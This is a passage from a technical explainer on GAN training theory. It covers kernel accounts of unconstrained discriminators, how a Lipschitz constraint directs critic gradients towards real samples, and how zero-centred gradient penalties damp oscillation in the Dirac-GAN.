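Here $t$ is the training time, roughly the number of steps times the learning rate, $f_t$ is the score at time $t$, $f_0$ is the score at the start, and $f_0-\rho$ is the starting error. If $T$ multiplies a pattern of errors by a number $\lambda$, then $\exp(-4tT)$ multiplies it by $e^{-4t\lambda}$, so patterns with a large $\lambda$ disappear early in training and those with a small $\lambda$ take much longer. The formula applies as written only at the training points, because $\rho$ is defined only there. Elsewhere,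 the score is $f_0$ plus the corrections that $T$ has spread from the training points.

### Two points, worked through

The previous section used one generated sample at 0 and one real sample at 3, and gave a discriminator with zero loss for every possible slope at 0. The kernel picks one of them. Suppose the starting score is zero everywhere, and take a simple Gaussian kernel $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ sets how far the influence of a training point reaches. With $\kappa = k(0,3)$, the solution becomes

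$$f_t(x) = \frac{1-e^{-2t(1-\kappa)}}{1-\kappa}\,\big[k(x,3)-k(x,0)\big].$$

After long training, the scores reach the loss's targets of −1 and +1. The slope at the generated sample is about 0.51 for $\ell=3$, about 0.03 for $\ell=1$, and only about 0.0000002 for $\ell=0.5$. As $\ell$ grows, the slope approaches 2/3, the slope of a straight line between the two scores. With a wide kernel, the discriminator therefore rises steadily towards the real sample, while with a narrow one it has a bump at each sample and is almost flat between them.

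The ramp gets higher with training time. With $\ell=3$, the slope at 0 is about 0.04 at $t=0.1$ and 0.28 at $t=1$, and it approaches 0.51 with further training. The slope is positive throughout, and it would be negative if the real sample were at −3. The gradient therefore carries information about where the real data are, even though the loss and the optimal scores are the same in both cases.

The example depends on the discriminator starting at zero. If its starting surface instead scores −1 at 0 and +1 at 3, all the errors are zero and the discriminator never changes, even if its slope at 0 is −5. In general, training corrects the scores at the data, but some of the starting surface remains between them however long training runs. Franceschi and colleagues set $f_0$ to zero in most of their experiments to remove these leftover gradients, which they describe as noise. In a working GAN,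 $f_0$ is a random network in the first round and the previous round's discriminator in every later one. These leftover gradients could explain part of the noise in Zhou and colleagues' pictures, though the pictures alone aren't enough to distinguish them from the effects of the optimizer.

The learned part of the surface is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, so it is as smooth as the kernel. Franceschi and colleagues prove that the trained discriminator is differentiable everywhere for smooth activations, and almost everywhere for ReLU networks whose layers have bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). If the kernel is also positive definite on the training points, so that every pattern of errors has a positive $\lambda$, the discriminator reaches the optimal score at every training point. If it starts from zero, it ends as the function that fits those scores with the smallest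 norm, a measure of size and roughness defined by the kernel. Its gradients therefore stay bounded even after long training.

### Tests in two dimensions

Franceschi and colleagues first checked whether the infinite-width formula describes networks of ordinary size. They held the generated and real points fixed and trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers, at several widths, for ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1. They compared these networks with the infinite-width solution at the matching training time of 1. At standard widths the discriminator surfaces were close to the infinite-width one, and they converged quickly towards it as width grew.

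In the next experiment, the generated points could move. There was no generator network, so each point followed its own gradient, for 20,000 iterations. The target was 500 points drawn from eight Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 5. The 500 generated points started from a standard Gaussian at the centre. Two further tests used 10,000 iterations and targets built from greyscale images, called Density and AB.

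The figures below give the remaining distance to the target for the least-squares loss, averaged over three runs. The distance is the Sinkhorn divergence, which is close to a Wasserstein distance, and lower is better.

| Target | RBF kernel | ReLU, infinite width | ReLU, 128 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Gaussians | 0.421 | 0.0756 | 3.07 |
| Density | 0.00753 | 0.00149 | 0.0153 |
| AB | 0.0113 | 0.00863 | 0.132 |

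The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is the Gaussian kernel of the two-point example, used here in place of a network's own kernel. The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network did better than the RBF kernel on all three targets, by a factor of more than five on the first two. To see why, the group plotted the gradient for one generated point and one real point. With ReLU networks, the gradient stayed large when the points were far apart, and with bias terms it also faded more slowly as they came together. With an RBF kernel that is too narrow, the gradient becomes too small to be useful when the points are far apart.

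Finite networks did much worse than the infinite-width formula. On the eight Gaussians, the network with 128 units per layer ended about forty times as far from the target as the formula did. Two differences in setup, besides width, may also explain the gap for the least-squares loss. The finite networks did not start from a zero surface, and the experimenters multiplied each point's gradient by 1 instead of the 1,000 used in the infinite-width case. On AB, the spread between runs was as large as the mean.

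Removing the bias terms usually increased the final distance. On Density, it rose from 0.00149 to 0.28 at infinite width, and from 0.0153 to 0.164 with 128 units. On AB, it rose from 0.00863 to 0.102 at infinite width, but with 128 units the network without bias did better, at 0.0257 against 0.132. The kernel explains why bias usually helps. Without it, $k(x,0)=0$ for every $x$, so training can never change the score at the origin. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the kernel without bias also cannot distinguish a single clump of data at $y/2$ from two half-sized clumps at 0 and $y$. In the plots, the surfaces without bias have abrupt streaks running towards the origin, which disrupt the movement of the points.

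A sigmoid-like activation gave the worst least-squares results on the eight Gaussians, 7.35 at infinite width and 7.41 with 128 units. All these runs used the same loss and data, so the architecture alone can determine whether the gradient is useful.

### The case against the constraint

Franceschi and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the Wasserstein GAN's loss with its Lipschitz limit removed. In the infinite-width limit, the score at $x$ is then

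$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + t\,\Big(\text{mean of } k(x,\cdot) \text{ over real samples} - \text{mean over generated samples}\Big).$$

The learned part grows in proportion to $t$ without limit, so stopping after a few steps partly limits its steepness. If the discriminator restarts from zero in every round, the generated points move in a way that reduces the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between distributions that compares their average kernel values. Other researchers had already proved convergence results for points that move this way. On Density and AB, the infinite-width ReLU network with this loss ended about 0.000000003 from the target. With 128 units per layer, the distances were 0.005 and 0.003.

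They take this as evidence against the common claim that useful gradients require the Wasserstein GAN's Lipschitz constraint. On their account, the network's kernel determines the discriminator's slope where the loss does not.

The kernel account is a persuasive explanation of why unconstrained GANs often train. It is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' main point, that the loss does not determine the discriminator's slope, so the network and optimizer do. The dispute is whether that is good enough. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that discriminators short of their optimum can behave differently, but argue that the optimum itself should behave well. Their five settings vary the architecture, the training time and possibly the starting weights, all of which determine the surface in the kernel account. If some of those combinations give noise, the user has to find ones that work by trial and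 error.

The objection has other limits:

- A network with a constant kernel cannot learn features, meaning internal representations adapted to the data, as real discriminators do. The approximation is also likely to be poor for deep, narrow networks such as the one with 64 layers of 128 units.
- For the least-squares loss, the theory guarantees that the gradient exists. It does not guarantee that following the gradient leads to the real data, because Franceschi and colleagues could not identify the quantity that the generator reduces. For the original GAN's loss, they have only an approximate formula for the discriminator, valid for short training times.
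- They did not analyse a critic that has both a neural architecture and a Lipschitz constraint, and left this to future work. Their results therefore can't show whether the constraint improves on what the architecture already provides.

### Learning where the divergence gives no signal

Five years earlier, *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) gave direct evidence that unconstrained GANs can succeed where the divergence theory predicts failure. It tested the original GAN, with its non-saturating loss, on a thought experiment proposed by Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, in which the real data lie on one line and the generated data on a parallel line. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is the same at any separation.

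They drew the real data from a Gaussian spread along a randomly placed line in a space of $d$ dimensions. The generator had the same form, $G(z) = zW + b$, and learned the direction $W$ and the offset $b$. The discriminator was a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each run lasted 200,000 generator steps, with five discriminator updates per step. The real and generated distributions were both Gaussian, so the team could compute the squared Fréchet distance between them directly from their means and covariances. The team averaged the results over 1,000 runs for each setting.

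The GAN learned the line, even in a run where the generator started on a line parallel to the data. Fedus and colleagues note that one success is enough to refute the claim that the task is impossible. The result fits the kernel account, since a small ReLU network trained for a few steps is likely to learn a function that slopes smoothly across the gap between two lines.

They also argue that the non-saturating loss brings together two widely separated Gaussians, even with an optimal discriminator, because the loss amplifies tiny differences in the discriminator's output. This example tests only whether the gradient vanishes. Gaussian densities overlap everywhere, so the optimal score already rises towards the real data when the two have equal spread. The parallel lines are a better test of the gradient's direction, because the loss does not determine the discriminator's values between them.

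But the fit could get worse as the number of dimensions rose with the learning rate held fixed. The GAN did reasonably well with 1, 5 or 10 discriminator updates per generator step, but the fit was bad with 100. Training the discriminator closer to its optimum made the generator worse, as expected from Zhou and colleagues' argument. The loss may be part of the reason, because on separable data the original GAN's scores can grow without limit, whereas least-squares scores settle at their targets.

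Of the GANs that Fedus and colleagues compared, the non-saturating GAN was the most sensitive to its settings, and both versions of the Wasserstein GAN were quite robust. Penalizing the size of the discriminator's gradient made the non-saturating GAN more robust and helped it cope with more discriminator updates, although extra updates still did not always bring a closer fit. Zhou and colleagues replied that the original GAN is not guaranteed to converge when its discriminator is optimal. That is compatible with the experiment, because the discriminator took only a few steps per round.

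## How a Lipschitz constraint points the gradient towards real samples

In an unconstrained GAN, the discriminator's slope at a generated sample depends on the network and the optimizer, because the loss does not determine it. In a Wasserstein GAN, the loss and the Lipschitz constraint together determine the slope along the lines that join generated samples to real ones. The proof starts from two ways of computing the Wasserstein-1 distance.

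### Two ways to compute one distance

One way is to move mass. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much mass travels from each generated point $x$ to each real point $y$. It has to use up all the generated mass and deliver exactly the real distribution. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_1(P_r,P_g) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\,\|y-x\|.$$

Suppose half the generated mass is at 0 and half at 1 on a line, and half the real mass is at 3 and half at 4. Sending 0 to 3 and 1 to 4 moves all the mass by 3. Sending 0 to 4 and 1 to 3 moves half of it by 4 and half by 2, which also averages 3. Nutz and Zhong (2026), in *Entropic regularization of Monge's problem*, call plain distance the most important example of a cost that allows several optimal plans for continuous distributions.

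A search over all plans is hopeless for images, so Wasserstein GANs rely on a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. It gives the same number as a maximum over functions, where $k(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$:

$$W_1(P_r,P_g) = \max_{f:\,k(f)\le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_r}[f(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_g}[f(x)].$$

Half of the theorem takes one line to prove. For any plan and any $f$ with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1,

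$$\mathbb{E}_{P_r}[f(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(y)-f(x)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\|y-x\|.$$

The equality holds because the plan starts from the generated distribution and ends at the real one. The inequality holds because the critic's score cannot change by more than the distance between two points. So no critic's gap can exceed the average distance that any plan moves the points. The harder part of the theorem is that the largest gap equals the smallest average distance. In the example, the critic $f(x)=x$ averages 3.5 on the real points and 0.5 on the generated ones. Its gap of 3 equals the average distance under both plans, so the critic and both plans are optimal.

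For an optimal critic $f^*$ and an optimal plan, the inequality above becomes an equality. No pair can have a score difference larger than its distance, so no pair can make up for another that falls short. With probability 1, every pair in the plan therefore satisfies

$$f^*(y)-f^*(x) = \|y-x\|.$$

### A slope of 1 all the way to the real sample

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed et al., 2017) uses this equality to derive the critic's gradient. Let $x$ be a generated sample, $y$ a real sample that the plan pairs with it, and $d$ the distance between them. Let $x_t = x + t(y-x)$ be the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to $y$.

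Under the Lipschitz constraint, the score can rise by at most $td$ between $x$ and $x_t$, and by at most $(1-t)d$ between $x_t$ and $y$. These limits sum to $d$, which is exactly the total rise, so the score must reach both of them. Therefore $f^*(x_t) = f^*(x)+td$ for every $t$, and the critic has slope 1 along the whole line from $x$ to $y$.

It remains to show that the gradient has no sideways part. Let $v = (y-x)/d$ be the unit vector from $x$ towards $y$. Where the critic is differentiable, its gradient is the sum of a part along $v$, which has length 1, and a perpendicular part $p$. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the gradient is $1+\|p\|^2$. A function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot have a gradient longer than 1, so $p=0$ and

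$$\nabla f^*(x_t) = \frac{y-x}{\|y-x\|}.$$

Setting $t=0$ gives the gradient at the generated sample. The Wasserstein generator's loss has $\psi'=-1$, so the generator pushes the sample straight towards $y$. If $x=(0,0)$ and $y=(3,4)$, the critic's output rises by 5 over a distance of 5, and its gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding a perpendicular slope of 0.3 would increase the gradient's length to about 1.04, above the limit of 1.

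The last step needs Euclidean distance. If distance were instead the sum of the horizontal and vertical differences, the function $f(x)=x_1+x_2$ would have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and would climb at the maximum rate from $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$, but its gradient is $(1,1)$, which does not point from $(0,0)$ towards $(3,1)$.

The direction in which a generated sample should move is unambiguous even when several plans are optimal and the sample has several possible partners. *A new method for determining Wasserstein 1 optimal transport maps* (Milne, Bilocq and Nachman, 2022) defines a *transport ray* as a longest possible segment on which a 1-Lipschitz function changes at the full rate. It shows that an optimal critic is differentiable everywhere inside a ray, with its gradient along the ray. Two rays can therefore meet only at their ends, because at an interior crossing the gradient would have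 to point two ways. According to Nutz and Zhong, every optimal plan moves mass only along these rays, and always in the same direction on each. *The Monge problem with vanishing gradient penalization* (2014) lists among its background facts that the rays depend only on the two distributions, not on the choice of critic. In the example with points at 0, 1, 3 and 4, the two plans pair the points differently, but both move all the mass to the right.

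### Corners in the critic

The proposition by Gulrajani and colleagues assumes that the optimal coupling has zero probability of pairing a generated sample with an identical real one, because such a pair defines no direction. This holds if the supports of the two distributions intersect only in a set of probability zero, as low-dimensional supports in general position do.

The proposition also assumes that $f^*$ is differentiable. Milne and colleagues show that this holds automatically inside a transport ray, but generated samples often sit at the ray's lower end. For example, with one generated sample at 0 and one real sample at 3, the critics $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=|x|$ are both optimal, because both score 0 at the generated sample and 3 at the real one. At the generated sample, $f(x)=x$ has slope 1, but $f(x)=|x|$ has a corner and therefore no gradient for the generator to use.

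In that example a smooth optimal critic exists, but sometimes there is none. If half the real mass is at −3, half is at 3, and the generated sample is at 0, every optimal critic climbs at a slope of 1 in both directions from 0. Between −3 and 3 it equals $|x|$ plus a constant, so it has a corner at 0.

If the generated distribution has a density, such corners have probability zero, and Milne and colleagues note that the critic's gradient then gives the direction of transport for almost every sample that has to move. A typical GAN generator has no density in the space of images, because its samples fill zero volume. Gulrajani and colleagues make the weaker claim that the formula holds wherever the critic is differentiable. A trained network has a gradient almost everywhere, but the theory does not determine what that gradient should be at a corner of the ideal critic.

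### Two Gaussians, one discriminator and one critic

*Wasserstein GAN* illustrates the benefit by training an original GAN discriminator and a Wasserstein critic to optimality on the same two Gaussians. The discriminator quickly learned to separate them and became flat across most of the space. The critic converged to a straight line with "remarkably clean gradients everywhere". The paper argues that the critic cannot saturate because its limited weights let it grow at most linearly.

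The experiment is more about vanishing gradients than about their direction. Suppose the generated samples have mean 0, the real ones have mean 6, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The original GAN's optimal score is then $6x-18$, a straight line that rises towards the real data. Only the factor from the minimax loss saturates, and it cuts the signal at the centre of the generated data to about 0.00000009. The optimal Wasserstein critic, $f(x)=x$, is also a straight line, and its signal has size 1 everywhere.

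The critic's advantage is clearer when the generator has missed part of the data. In the earlier example of mode collapse, where the generator matches cluster A and misses cluster B, the least-squares score was almost flat at the centre of A. The optimal critic is a plane that rises from A to B with a slope of 1, so it pushes every generated sample in A towards B, including those that should stay where they are. Its gap is 5, because half the generated mass has to move ten units.

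### Same distance, no direction

It would be natural to credit the Wasserstein distance for this. Zhou and colleagues test that idea with a relaxed dual, which maximizes the same gap in average scores but limits the score difference only between a real point and a generated one:

$$f(y)-f(x) \le \|y-x\| \quad\text{for all real } y \text{ and generated } x.$$

The maximum is still $W_1$. It cannot be smaller, because every 1-Lipschitz function satisfies the weaker constraint, and it cannot be larger, because the one-line proof above uses the constraint only between real and generated points.

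In their example, generated samples are uniform on the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, and real samples are uniform on the segment from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The optimal transport plan moves every generated point one unit to the right, so $W_1 = 1$. Under the relaxed dual, a function that scores 0 on the generated segment and 1 on the real one is optimal. Its gap of 1 equals $W_1$, and it satisfies the constraint because every real point is at least 1 away from every generated point.

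This function has no prescribed value anywhere else. One way to fill in the space between the segments is

$$f_c(x) = x_1 + c\,x_1(1-x_1).$$

For every $c$, it scores 0 on one segment and 1 on the other, and its rightward slope at the generated segment is $1+c$. With $c=0$ the generator gets the correct push, with $c=-1$ it gets none, and with $c=-6$ it gets a push of size 5 away from the real data. All three choices of $c$ are optimal and give exactly the right distance, so the relaxed dual has the same fault as the least-squares loss.

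The full Lipschitz constraint excludes every $c$ except 0. Each generated point $(0,h)$ has $(1,h)$ as its partner, so the critic has to rise by 1 between them, at a slope of 1 the whole way. The score also has to be constant along the generated segment. If $f(0,h)$ were larger than $f(0,h')$ by $\delta$, then $f(1,h)$ would be larger than $f(0,h')$ by $1+\delta$. These two points are only $\sqrt{1+(h-h')^2}$ apart, so $\delta$ can be at most $(h-h')^2/2$. A function whose changes are that small over short distances has zero slope, so it is constant. Therefore

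$$f^*(x) = x_1 + \text{constant}$$

everywhere between the two segments, and the gradient there is $(1,0)$. To the left of the generated segment the critic still has some freedom, so the gradient on the segment itself is $(1,0)$ only if the critic is differentiable there.

The relaxed and full constraints give the same distance and, up to a constant, the same scores on the data. They differ only in how they restrict the scores in the space around the data, but this difference determines whether the gradient is useless or correct. The preprint by Zhou and colleagues adds that the two constraints coincide if both supports fill the whole space, which rarely happens in a GAN.

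### Lipschitz GANs

If the constraint supplies the direction, it should also work with losses that have nothing to do with the Wasserstein distance. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a *Lipschitz GAN* as any GAN whose critic minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\phi_g(f(g(z)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_r}\big[\phi_r(f(x))\big] + \lambda\,k(f)^2.$$

The last term penalizes the critic's steepest slope instead of capping it at 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The losses have to meet three conditions:

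- $\phi_g' > 0$ and $\phi_r' < 0$, so lowering a generated sample's score always reduces the loss, and so does raising a real sample's score.
- $\phi_g'' \ge 0$ and $\phi_r'' \ge 0$, so both losses are convex.
- Some score $a$ has $\phi_g'(a)+\phi_r'(a)=0$, so the two pulls can balance.

The Wasserstein loss qualifies, and so does the original GAN's loss, even though its gradients are uninformative without the penalty. Two other examples are $\phi_g(t)=\phi_r(-t)=e^t$ and $\phi_g(t)=\phi_r(-t)=t+\sqrt{t^2+1}$.

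Squared error does not qualify, because lowering a generated sample's score below its target raises the loss. The penalty can still help a least-squares GAN. Suppose there is one generated sample at 0 and one real sample at 3, with targets −1 and +1. Without a penalty, any slope at the generated sample is compatible with zero loss. With $\lambda=1$, the best scores are about −0.69 and +0.69, and the critic must follow a straight line between them with a slope of about 0.46. If half the generated mass is moved to −100, the critic's steepest slope becomes 0.4, and the sample at −100 can reach its target of −1 exactly. The steepness limit no longer constrains that sample's score, so its slope is arbitrary again. A loss without a target would keep lowering this sample's score until the steepness limit stopped it. Zhou and colleagues say that a suitable $\lambda$ may keep every sample away from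 its target when the data are bounded.

### Pairs that bound each other

Two points *bound* each other if their scores differ by the largest amount that the critic's Lipschitz constant $k(f^*)$ allows, $|f^*(y)-f^*(x)| = k(f^*)\,\|y-x\|$. Three theorems by Zhou and colleagues show that such pairs exist, that they join generated samples to real ones, and that the gradient follows the line between the two points.

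Theorem 2 assumes that the optimal critic exists and is smooth. Under this assumption, any point $x$ where a slight change in score would lower the loss has some other point that bounds it. This includes every point that lies in only one of the two supports. If a generated sample had no such bounding point, the critic would be less steep than its limit all around the sample. Lowering the critic slightly near the sample would then reduce the sample's score without raising the steepest slope anywhere. The loss would fall, so the critic could not have been optimal.

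Theorem 3 shows that a generated sample of this kind has a real sample that bounds it from above. If every point that bounds the generated sample from above would also reduce the loss by scoring lower, the critic could still reduce the loss by lowering the scores of the sample and all of those points together, which would leave the score differences within the group unchanged. So at least one point in the group must reduce the loss by scoring higher, and only a point with real mass can do so. The reverse also holds: every real sample whose score would rise without the constraint has a generated sample that bounds it.

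The proof of Theorem 4 is the same argument for the Wasserstein critic, with $k$ in place of 1. If $f^*(y)-f^*(x)=k\|y-x\|$ and the critic is differentiable, the gradient at every point between $x$ and $y$ is $k$ times the unit vector from $x$ to $y$. So when the supports are disjoint, the gradient at every generated sample points at some real sample.

Unlike the pairs of a Wasserstein critic, these pairs need not follow the optimal transport plan. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that changing the loss preserves the gradient's direction towards some real sample but not the optimal matching.

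The steepness also varies during training. For the Wasserstein loss, a critic with steepness $k$ can open a gap of at most $kW_1$, so the penalized critic minimizes $-kW_1+\lambda k^2$, which gives $k=W_1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, the steepness is ½ for the two parallel segments, and it shrinks to zero as the generator approaches the real data. Under a plain cap of 1, every 1-Lipschitz function is optimal once the distributions match, so a generator that already matches the data can still receive a gradient of size 1. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend penalizing the steepness of Wasserstein critics too.

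Their Theorem 1 also states that the optimal critic exists and is unique if at least one of the two losses is strictly convex. The proof in the appendix establishes uniqueness only on the supports. This removes the free constant that made a Wasserstein critic's scores drift during training in their experiments, but it does not rule out corners at the generated samples.

### Checking the direction

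Zhou and colleagues tested the gradient's direction with the Wasserstein loss, the original GAN's loss, and the two further examples above. They held the generated samples fixed and trained only the critic. In the first test, the real data were two Gaussians in a plane, and the generated data were one Gaussian close to one of them. For all four losses, the plotted gradient at each generated sample pointed towards a real sample.

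The second test used only ten real images, so that it was feasible to train the critic to its optimum. These came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and were paired with ten images of noise. Each row of results shows a noise image with growing multiples of the critic's gradient added to it, next to the nearest real image. The rows pass from noise to a recognizable photograph from the set of ten, and the results were almost identical for all four losses.

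The image test is stronger evidence than the plots in the plane. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a random gradient would almost certainly not lead to one of the ten photographs. However, neither test includes measured angles, and a test with ten fixed images is much simpler than a real training run, where the generator changes and the critic is only ever given a small sample of the data. Even on this small problem, the standard gradient penalties failed to find the optimal critic.

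When a GAN generates text, the real and generated distributions have disjoint supports. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a GAN to write strings of 32 characters. Each real character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, while the generator produces a vector of probabilities, which almost never has that form. An unconstrained discriminator can reject everything that is not exactly a 1 and zeros. Gulrajani and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz constraint forces the critic to slope from every vector of probabilities towards the real characters. Their Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty learned much of English spelling but made frequent mistakes, and they could not get comparable results with the standard GAN loss. They did not measure the critic's gradients, so the experiment supports their explanation only indirectly.

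### Does this guarantee convergence?

Zhou and colleagues make the strongest claim in their preprint. Because the gradient at each generated sample points towards a real one, they conclude that the generated distribution moves towards the real one at every step and that "the convergence of GANs is guaranteed". They are a little more careful in the 2019 version, but still claim that every update pulls the generated distribution towards the real one.

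Moving generated samples closer to a real sample does not always reduce $W_1$. Suppose half the real mass is at −3 and half at 3, and the generator has collapsed to the single value 1. Moving all its samples to 2 brings them closer to the real sample at 3, but the average distance to the real data stays the same, since $(2+4)/2=(1+5)/2=3$, and so does $W_1$. The theorems exclude this case only because they assume a smooth critic. The exact critic has a corner at the generated sample, and a trained network that smooths out the corner will slope towards one side or the other.

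The example also shows why the gradients do not determine whether the generator covers all the data. The critic's gradient depends only on position, so samples at the same point get the same gradient. They can separate only if the generator's weights turn that gradient into different movements for different random inputs. *Wasserstein GAN* claims that training the critic to optimality makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse comes from the generator moving towards the highest score of a fixed discriminator. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, counts mode collapse among the problems that the Wasserstein objective does not remove. Zhao's view is better supported, since in the example a collapsed generator gets no usable gradient even from an exact critic.

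The reverse half of Theorem 3 partly addresses coverage. When the supports are disjoint, each real sample has a generated sample that bounds it, so an optimal critic cannot leave out part of the real data. But the theorem does not limit how many generated samples move towards the same real one. The gradients also don't indicate how far a sample should move, because their length is $k$ however far away the real sample is.

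There is a better argument for progress with the Wasserstein loss. *Wasserstein GAN* proves that, with an optimal critic, the gradient of the generator's loss with respect to its weights equals the gradient of $W_1$, wherever both exist. A small enough gradient descent step therefore reduces the distance whenever the gradient is nonzero. This does not rule out local minima where the generator is still far from the data, and the guarantee no longer holds if the critic is not optimal.

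According to part of Theorem 2, the only equilibrium between critic and generator is the one where the two distributions match and the critic is flat. The proof lets every generated sample move freely, whereas a real generator moves all of them through shared weights. Even when the equilibrium is unique, training may not reach it. Zhao gives the standard example of a game in which one player picks $x$ to minimize $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to maximize it. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, but if both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, they circle around it, and each step multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, they are about 64% further away after 100 steps.

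Retraining the critic to its optimum before every generator step would prevent this circling, and is the procedure the theorems describe. *Wasserstein GAN* and the work of Gulrajani and colleagues instead both use five critic steps per generator step by default.

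## What an exact Lipschitz critic still fails to tell the generator

Suppose the critic reaches its optimum before every generator step, satisfies its Lipschitz constraint exactly, and has a gradient at every generated sample. The last condition can fail because an optimal critic can have a corner at a generated sample, as *Kantorovich Strikes Back!* (2022) points out. Where the gradient exists, it points along a transport ray towards a real sample. It doesn't show how far away that sample is or what share of the generated mass has to move, and it can push samples that are already in the right place.

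### Direction without distance

When the critic's Lipschitz constant is capped at 1, its slope at a generated sample is 1 whether the real sample at the end of its ray is 0.001 away or 100 away. If a generator step moves each sample by 0.1, the far sample needs a thousand steps to reach its target, while the near one overshoots by 0.099.

The problem is especially clear in *Trust the Critics* (2021), which has no generator and instead moves the samples along the gradients of a series of critics. The paper warns that too large a step overshoots, and it recommends basing the step size on the distance the samples have to travel. If every sample has to travel at least $\eta$, a step of size $\eta$ lowers the Wasserstein-1 distance by exactly $\eta$.

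Milne and colleagues set the step size equal to their estimate of the Wasserstein-1 distance. This requires no extra computation, because the distance is the gap in average scores that the critic already achieves. But the distance is an average over all samples. If half the generated mass has to travel 1 unit and the other half 5, the distance is 3, so a step of 3 carries the first half 2 units too far and leaves the second half 2 units short. The next step, of size 2, puts both on target, a correction that a generator with a fixed learning rate lacks.

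### The Dirac-GAN

To study how training behaves near the real data, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced a GAN to two parameters, $\theta$ and $w$. All the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its samples at $\theta$, and the score is a straight line through the origin, $f(x)=wx$. They call this the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which has all its mass at one point. They note that straight lines achieve the same Jensen–Shannon divergence as the class of all functions, or the same Wasserstein distance when both are under a Lipschitz limit.

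With the Wasserstein loss, where higher scores mean "more real", the critic lowers $w\theta$ and the generator raises it. Under the cap $|w|\le 1$, the optimal critic has $w=-1$ when $\theta$ is positive and $w=1$ when $\theta$ is negative. If $\theta$ starts at 0.25 and each generator step has size 0.1, the samples move to 0.15, then 0.05, and then alternate forever between −0.05 and 0.05. From then on the error never exceeds one step, so a smaller learning rate gives a closer fit and a shrinking one gives convergence.

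A critic that takes a fixed number of steps per round does worse. The optimal $w$ jumps from −1 to 1 as $\theta$ crosses zero, and a few small steps can't follow the jump. With infinitely small steps and the cap inactive, the two numbers change at the rates

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -\theta.$$

The sum $\theta^2+w^2$ then stays constant, because its rate of change is $2\theta w - 2w\theta = 0$. If training starts at $\theta=1$ and $w=0$, the slope steepens as the samples approach the real data and is steepest when they arrive, so they overshoot and continue to $\theta=-1$.

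When the generator and critic update simultaneously with finite steps, they spiral outwards, as in Zhao's example where one player minimizes $xy$ and the other maximizes it. When they take turns, Mescheder and colleagues find that they circle without settling, provided $h\sqrt{n_g n_d}$ is at most 2, where $h$ is the learning rate and $n_g$ and $n_d$ are the numbers of generator and critic steps. With one generator step, five critic steps and $h=0.1$, this quantity is about 0.22, well below the limit. The extra critic steps change the size of the steps around the circle but add no damping.

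The original GAN circles too. With the non-saturating loss and infinitely small steps it converges, but getting ten times closer to equilibrium takes about a hundred times as long. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) repeats the analysis for a newer loss that depends on the difference between a real score and a generated one. In the Dirac-GAN the real score is always 0, so the difference is the generated score and the circling is identical.

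The underlying cause is that the critic's loss, $w\theta$, is zero for every $w$ once $\theta=0$, so nothing makes the critic flatten out even if the generator starts exactly on the real data. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same happens in larger GANs whose real data fill only a thin support, because the loss does not stop the discriminator from sloping in directions that lead off it.

### Penalties centred on zero

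A *zero-centred* gradient penalty supplies the missing pull towards a flat critic. In the Dirac-GAN it adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}w^2$ to the critic's loss, so $dw/dt$ becomes $-\theta-\gamma w$. Combining the two equations gives

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \gamma\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} + \theta = 0,$$

which describes a weight on a spring with friction $\gamma$. Any positive friction brings it to rest at $\theta=0$.

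How quickly the samples reach the real data depends on the friction $\gamma$. If they start at $\theta=1$ with $w=0$, then at the critical value $\gamma=2$ they approach without oscillating and are about 0.0005 away at time 10. At $\gamma=0.2$ they are still oscillating at time 10, with an amplitude of about 0.37. At $\gamma=10$ they don't oscillate, but they approach so slowly that they are also about 0.37 away. For the original GAN the critical value is $\gamma=1$, because its loss is half as steep at a score of zero. Adding noise to the inputs, Arjovsky and Bottou's remedy, also damps the original GAN, but the damping is proportional to the curvature of the loss, so it has no effect with the linear Wasserstein loss.

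The penalty also helps an exact critic. The value of $w$ that minimizes $w\theta+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}w^2$ is $-\theta/\gamma$, so the slope is now proportional to the remaining distance to the real data. Each generator step multiplies that distance by $1-h/\gamma$, so the samples converge to the real data.

The penalty on the steepest slope that gave $k=W_1/(2\lambda)$ earlier was also centred on zero. Lemma 15 of Zhou and colleagues, by which the best gap of a Wasserstein critic is proportional to its steepness, extends that result to a penalty $\lambda(k-k_0)^2$ that aims at some other slope $k_0$:

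$$k = k_0 + \frac{W_1}{2\lambda}.$$

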